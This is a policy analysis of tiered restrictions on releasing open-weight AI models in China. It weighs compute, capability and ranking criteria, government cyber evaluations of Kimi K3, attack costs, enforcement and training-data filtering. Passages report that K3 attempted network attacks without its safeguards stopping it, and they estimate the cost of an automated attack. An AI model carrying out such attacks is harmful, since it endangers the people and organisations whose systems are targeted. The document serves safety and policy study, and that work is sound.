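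The formula works less well for rare but extreme misuse. Unless evaluators also counted possible victims, a specialist biology model with a few dozen users might score 9 for damage but only 1 for affected users. That would give it an impact of 5.8, well below the drug chatbot's. Jia Kun and colleagues avoid this result by leaving catastrophic risks out of the three grades and referring them to specialists. This is sensible, but their numbers therefore do not help with the models that Huang Li most wants to withhold.

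They also justify using only three grades by arguing that language models still run in controlled environments, where their behaviour and effects are predictable. This may be true of a company's own chatbot, but it isn't true of open weights that other people run on their own computers.

A model becomes popular only after release, so officials could use popularity to decide which companies must provide a support line, monitor incidents or publish corrections. The EU similarly treats reach as one factor that can lead to designation. It presumes a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Like the Model Law's user threshold, this number is easy to check for an API but almost meaningless for downloaded weights.

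Strategic importance is sometimes clear before training, for example when a company is building a model to design advanced chips. It is harder to judge for a general model, whose most valuable ability may appear only in testing. The criterion is also loose enough that a developer can describe an important advance as routine, and an official can call almost any strong model strategic. Written reasons and an expiry date for each classification would help. If officials had to renew each one every six months, they would have to check whether China still had an advantage to protect.

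### Dangerous capability

Of the five criteria, dangerous capability is closest to the usual reason for keeping weights private, which is that they could help someone cause serious harm. Under this criterion, model A would count as dangerous if the biology training had worked, and models B and C would not be restricted if they turned out to be harmless.

The drawback of a rule based on capability is that a developer can't be sure of a model's tier until the model is finished. The developer can test early versions during training, but by the time it has a firm result, it has spent the money and wants to release its product. The rule also depends on the quality of the tests, and a developer can make a strong model look weak by giving it poor tools, too little time or too few attempts.

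The criterion will stay useful longer than a compute limit, because "carries out a complete attack on a defended network" will mean much the same in 2029 as in 2026, however much training costs by then. The tests still need replacing, because questions and answers leak onto the internet and developers may train on them, knowingly or not. Officials may also reasonably relax the standard as defences improve, for instance once companies have fixed most of the flaws that a model can exploit.

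A practical scheme could use compute to select large models for testing and a separate criterion to select small specialised ones. Developers know what they put into their training data, so regulators could ask them whether a model has had substantial training on dangerous pathogens or on code that exploits software flaws. The export draft already classifies models partly by their training data, though its aim is to protect important data. Asking about dangerous subjects in a similar way would put the specialised version of model A on the list for testing before anyone uploaded it.

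### Position relative to other models

DeepSeek's levels and the export draft's top-ten condition both depend on what other models can do. DeepSeek compares models separately for each danger, while the draft reportedly uses one overall ranking. This difference matters because a model's rank depends heavily on the test.

The Wire China reports that Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of the frontend coding leaderboard within a day of launching. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* shows that it was second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by AI agents. Neither test measures whether a model can help with a weapon. DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows more clearly that a model can rank high without leading in dangerous abilities, since it is in South Reviews' top ten but trailed the leaders in all of Concordia AI's tests of those abilities.

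A general ranking is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, though it may be a fair measure of its commercial or strategic value. Regulators can also see the ranking fairly early if the company offers the model as a hosted service before releasing the weights. Kimi promised in its launch announcement to release K3's weights by 27 July, so a regulator could have seen the coding result more than a week before that deadline.

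Under a relative limit, any developer who releases a stronger model raises the permitted level for everyone else. Suppose five Chinese companies are holding back models that can find serious flaws in hospital software, because each is better at it than any open model. A sixth developer, perhaps in another country, then releases a stronger model without testing it. All five held-back models are now weaker than the strongest open one. Under DeepSeek's levels, they would drop to L1 for cyberattacks and require no red-line analysis, even though their capabilities had not changed.

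A relative limit also gives companies a reason to wait before publishing. If two companies have equally capable models, the first to publish faces the stricter procedure, and the second may benefit from the new baseline. The world's least careful developer could therefore set the standard for companies that are trying to be careful.

Fu and colleagues' incremental-risk test is a serious argument for accepting this, and it is persuasive when the two models are close substitutes. It is less persuasive if the new model is easier to run on cheap computers or is good at a different part of the task. Such a model may help people who could not use the first, even if its overall score is lower.

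The draft's top-ten condition can also be too strict. Some developers will always need a permit, even if all of the top ten models are harmless. Companies would also find it hard to plan, because their status would depend on when other companies release models.

Regulators could reduce the upward drift by comparing new models with a fixed set, such as the open models available on 1 January 2027. They would still see how much a new model adds, but one careless release would not change the standard for later models. They would also need an absolute limit on harm, because the fixed set might already include a dangerous model.

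### Evidence that could favour one criterion

Researchers could check whether compute is a good filter by running the same hacking and biology tests on a large sample of open models, including small specialised ones. Suppose 40 models gave worrying results. If 38 of them had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a limit at that level would identify nearly all the models that needed a closer look. If only 20 had, the limit would miss half of them, and officials should rely more on training data and direct tests. The researchers should also count the harmless models above the limit, since their developers would pay for unnecessary testing.

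Past incidents are less useful for deciding a model's tier. Jia Kun and colleagues analysed 523 cases from 2021 to 2024 and found that outsiders had deliberately triggered 268, while the other 255 arose from the models' own faults. Both misuse and malfunction therefore deserve attention, but these cases cannot show how often a much stronger open model would lead to a catastrophe, because few such models existed then.

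The case for strategic importance would be stronger if secrecy gave China a useful lead. Researchers could test this by comparing how long foreign developers took to match Chinese advances that were published and those that companies kept private. If rivals caught up within three months either way, withholding weights would give up the benefits of open release for very little gain. Chen Bing's argument for controlling core technology would be more convincing if rivals took two years to match the private advances.

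Choosing between a relative and an absolute limit on danger requires an experiment with people. Researchers could give three similar groups the same safe stand-in for a dangerous task, such as a difficult laboratory procedure. One group would have only ordinary tools, the second the best existing open model, and the third the new model. Suppose the groups completed 10%, 40% and 43% of the steps. Under a relative rule, officials would judge the new model by the three points it added and would probably allow its release. That would be reasonable if people could already cause serious harm at 40%. But if serious harm became possible only at 45%, the new model would have used up three of the five remaining points, and an absolute limit would give officials a reason to stop before the next release.

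## Whether tiers would reduce risk, and at what cost

Even a reliable test of danger is useful only if withholding a model changes what attackers can do. All the tiered proposals assume that withholding has this effect, and that regulators would withhold few enough models to leave most of them open. The most detailed public evidence on the first assumption comes from an official assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

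### Kimi K3's cyber capabilities

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 while it was available only as a hosted service. They published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack, and gives credit for each stage completed. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open model in June. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running arbitrary code on the target. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

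The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best US models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

The evaluators concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. But the simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and was designed to contain a route to the goal. K3 also succeeded in only one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

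These results put K3 between the best open and the best closed models. The four models known to have completed the attack before K3 were all closed, and their public versions have safeguards that the evaluators switched off for testing. Withholding K3 would therefore have hindered an attacker whom US companies would block.

The difference would have been temporary. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute regards the gap as time for defenders to fix flaws using the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. If China had held such models back for six months and nobody else had published an equivalent, defenders would have had ten to thirteen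 months.

### Computing power as a barrier to misuse

The Zhipu engineer whom Cheung and Wang interviewed would expect little benefit even from that delay, because few people have the hardware to run the largest models at a threatening scale. Tech Policy Press supports that premise, reporting that running the most capable open models at full capacity can require hardware costing millions of dollars.

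A single attack needs far less. UK AISI estimated the cost of one attempt at "The Last Ones", using up to 100 million tokens, from the developers' advertised prices:

| Model | Cost of one attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 |

The cheapest of these models was also the weakest, so a low price does not guarantee a successful attack. But if an attempt with K3 cost about as much as one with GLM-5.2, a complete attack on a similar network would cost $460 on average at a success rate of one in ten. The attacker would not need to own special hardware.

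An attacker who pays a hosting company for access to K3 risks being noticed, and running a private copy requires renting servers with well over a terabyte of memory. Smaller models are easier to run privately. Meinhardt and colleagues describe how DeepSeek trained models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1. Compressed to four bits per parameter, the largest of these needs about 35 gigabytes of memory, which a well-equipped workstation can provide. Evaluators would have to test how much hacking ability remains after this kind of shrinking.

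The engineer's argument is sound for harms that require running thousands of copies of a model for months, which only a government or a large company could pay for, but it fails where one success is enough, as with an attack on a hospital or help with a biological weapon. A regulator could reasonably treat a model more lightly if it is dangerous only at great scale.

### Enforcement after release

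Officials cannot recall K3 or GLM-5.2, but they can make public copies harder to find. According to the newsletter chinapolicy, the Cyberspace Administration's enforcement campaigns now extend to open-source sites. A site can face penalties for failing to check users' identities or promptly remove problematic models. This gives officials power over ModelScope, but not over Hugging Face, which is based abroad and has more than ten times as many models. Beijing could order a Chinese developer to delete its page there, but could not make someone in another country delete a copy.

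Derivative models that become dangerous after release pose a similar problem. Sites cannot test them all, but they could concentrate on the popular ones. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's figures for January to August 2026, reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Checking that small group would protect ordinary users from a widely shared dangerous derivative, but it would not stop a criminal who retrains a model privately and never uploads the result. Regulators can address that risk only before the original model is released, by considering what capabilities cheap retraining could add when they set its tier.

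Chinese tiers could reduce risk even if other countries kept releasing open models freely, because most of the leading open models have been Chinese. On 4 December 2025, 23 of the 25 highest-ranked open models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, were Chinese, according to the table in Meinhardt and colleagues. The other two came from France's Mistral and from OpenAI. If the pattern still holds, an attacker denied the best Chinese models would have few equally good open alternatives, and restricting releases in China would achieve more than restricting them in any other country. However, the ranking is a year old and measures general quality, whereas a small model with dangerous biological skills could come from any country.

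Once a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model, a Chinese ban protects almost nobody but still has drawbacks. A decision to withhold a model should therefore lapse or come up for review at that point if the two models are close substitutes.

Another weakness of voluntary restraint is that a company can take down a policy it has published. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (Guancha, 2026) reports that a summary of DeepSeek's release policy appeared on the company's website on the evening of 3 December and was gone on the 4th. Guancha, a Shanghai news site, gave no explanation for the removal. DeepSeek may still follow the policy internally, but outsiders can now hold it only to saved copies.

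### Removing dangerous skills before release

Some developers are trying to reduce the danger without withholding their models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding material. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

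On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model, K3.1 Pro, scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar unfiltered version. K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor, so the filter slowed the growth of hacking ability in open models but didn't stop it. General programming skill seems to bring some hacking skill with it.

Tencent announced its open model Hy4 on 4 November and said it had limited the cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). It left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems, but still taught the model to find and help fix flaws. Its testers saw no sign that Hy4 raised the risk of hacking or made harmful biological experiments much easier. Tencent promised to publish the safety results later, along with the weights,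 according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026).

Defensive and offensive skills overlap, because an attacker also has to find a flaw before exploiting it. Still, Tencent's approach partly answers the complaint that restrictions deprive defenders of tools they need. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) uses the break-in at Hugging Face to argue that closed models are not inherently safer. But a model with only defensive training might have managed the log analysis that the site's security team needed. The incident is a good reason to keep such skills in open models, but a weaker reason to release open models that can write attack code.

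If filtering still works after a model is retrained, fewer models would need to be in the top tier, which would lower the cost of the tiers.

### How much openness tiers would leave

Withholding a few of the largest models would leave most files unaffected but could affect a large share of use. The available figures measure different things. Hugging Face (2026) and *The ATOM Report* (2026) both count downloads, and *The ATOM Report* dates China's lead over the United States in open models to the summer of 2025. Xinhua gives the share of tokens that passed through a gateway run by the American company Vercel, which customers use to send requests to many models.

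| Measure | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models' share of Hugging Face downloads | 41% | Year to spring 2026 | Hugging Face |
| Share of all-time downloads going to models under 1 billion parameters | 83% | To August 2026 | The AI Wire |
| Open models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway | 54% (record: 62%) | 25 August 2026 (record: 22 August) | Xinhua |
| Chinese local government agencies using their own versions of DeepSeek models | At least 72 | March 2025 | Meinhardt and colleagues |

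The 41% is far above the 17.1% that Meinhardt and colleagues gave for the year to August 2025. Some of the difference may be real growth, but the two counts may also treat models without a clear home country differently, and these account for about half of all downloads.

Download counts clearly support the second assumption. Small models dominate, and no model released in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded. But a hosting company can download a large model once and serve thousands of customers with it, so token counts are a better guide to the use of the biggest models. Measured in tokens, open models sometimes carry more traffic than closed ones on Vercel's gateway, which Xinhua attributes mainly to several Chinese models. Xinhua is state media, and it chose two days that favored open models on a single gateway. Its figures also cover all open models, so they do not show what share of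 traffic a top tier would remove.

### The cost to developers, chipmakers and users

Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching K3 because it ran out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other organisations run the model for customers Moonshot could not serve. Chinese developers are generally short of computing capacity. Cheung and Wang put the 2025 AI spending of the four biggest American technology firms at $350 billion or more, and that of their Chinese rivals at less than $40 billion in total. A developer barred from publishing could still reach some of the customers it could not serve itself by giving the weights to a few cloud companies under contract. But each additional host could leak the weights, and a foreign host would need an ordinary export permit under the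 October draft.

Chipmakers benefit from open weights because they can tune their hardware and software to the model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, so such tuning is valuable. Zheng and Li (2025), in *人工智能时代的开源与闭源技术模式探讨*, say that shipments of Huawei's Ascend chips surged after the company open-sourced MindSpore, its framework for building AI models. They give no figures, and MindSpore is not a model, so this is only indirect evidence about the effect of releasing weights. If a model's weights were withheld, Huawei could still get them confidentially, but smaller chip companies and independent programmers would be more likely to lose access.

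Government agencies and banks that run models offline could also receive private copies, and DeepSeek has already installed models on the premises of Chinese public bodies. These users would no longer be able to choose freely among suppliers and might pay more.

Users abroad have no such substitute. Harvey, an American legal technology company, built its legal model Tenet on Kimi K3, and Russian developers also often build on Chinese models, as *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск своих моделей с открытым исходным кодом* (BFM.ru, 2026) notes. The chief operating officer of OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, told Dataconomy that US firms rely heavily on Chinese open models in their automated workflows. Many of these users could manage with a six-month-old model, but those competing at the frontier could not and might switch permanently to a different base model.

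Delaying the release of the most capable models would hurt China as well as the models' users. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads to improvements that attract more adopters. Delays would weaken this cycle most if a foreign rival kept publishing its best models. They would matter less if few models were withheld and slightly weaker versions stayed open.

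Paperwork in the lower tiers threatens small developers more than a ban at the top, since few of them will train a model capable enough to be banned. The chinapolicy newsletter warns that filings and evaluation standards fall hardest on small firms and may push them elsewhere. It also profiles Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute, who opposes copying the rules for closed models but wants to classify open-source AI by risk. A scheme could meet both concerns by requiring nothing from the lowest tier.

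### Commercial reasons for closing models

A ban on publishing a model has no downside if the developer would have kept it closed anyway. Alibaba kept Qwen-3.7 proprietary, then announced on 19 July that Qwen-3.8 would be open. The Strategist attributes the change to Xi Jinping's call for openness. In August, Alibaba published the weights of a model in its top "Max" class for the first time.

Companies are also divided internally over open release. Moonshot technicians told The Strategist's author in May that the research team favoured it, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. At Alibaba, the technical team argued in January for releasing weights in full, while management prioritised API revenue, according to Chinese media reports that Cheung and Wang cite. Moonshot compromised by publishing K3's weights under a restrictive licence, as *Kimi K3 weights are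 open (with an asterisk)* reports. Such a licence protects income but does not stop attackers from using the model.

When companies close models for commercial reasons, tiers therefore have fewer drawbacks and fewer benefits, because regulators would partly be forbidding releases that companies had already decided against. But these decisions can't replace a safety rule, because companies close the models that earn the most and may openly release a dangerous model that has few paying customers. Alibaba's reversal also shows that political encouragement can quickly change a commercial decision.

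Unclear tiers could lead companies to keep models closed that regulators would have let them release. Suppose open release would raise a company's income by 30%, but planning its business around release and then being refused would cut income by 50%. Planning for release makes sense only if the company thinks the chance of refusal is below 37.5%. A vague rule can raise the company's estimate of that chance even if officials intend to refuse almost no one.

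Such fears spread easily. After DeepSeek released its policy, many developers worried that the company would stop publishing models, even though the document opened by reaffirming its commitment to open weights. So far, the fears are about what companies might do. After the October export draft appeared, Moonshot and Tencent both announced plans to publish weights, so the draft had not made them close their newest models.

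### Which objections defeat tiering

A published model cannot be recalled, so classifying it only after publication comes too late to prevent misuse. This objection applies to the Scholars' Draft's registration system if the system is meant to prevent misuse. A permanent ban on release loses its point once an equivalent model is available from another country. Neither objection rules out a temporary hold, imposed before release, on a model that has shown a dangerous ability in tests.

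The computing-power argument and the problem of derivatives only limit what such a hold can achieve. The economic costs are a reason to limit how many models it covers. Chipmakers, hosts and foreign users depend on the leading general models, so these costs would become a decisive objection if the top tier grew to include all of those models, as it eventually would under a fixed size limit.

The remaining disputes turn on facts that researchers and companies could collect:

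- **Time gained.** Evaluators could run "The Last Ones" on every major open model and record how long it takes a foreign developer to match K3. A gap of one month would make a hold nearly pointless, while a year would give defenders time for substantial repairs.
- **Durability of filtering.** A team with a fixed budget could retrain K3.1 Pro on hacking data and see whether its score climbs back to 90.5%. If a few thousand dollars were enough, filtering would be no substitute for withholding.
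- **Attackers' choices.** Investigators could record which model an attacker used, its size, and whether it ran on a commercial host or a private server. This would test the engineer's claim directly.
- **Use of the largest models.** Hosting companies could publish token counts by model, which would show how much activity a given threshold would affect.
- **Early closure.** Developers could tell a regulator in confidence which planned releases they had cancelled, and whether the reason was revenue, safety or uncertainty about the rules.
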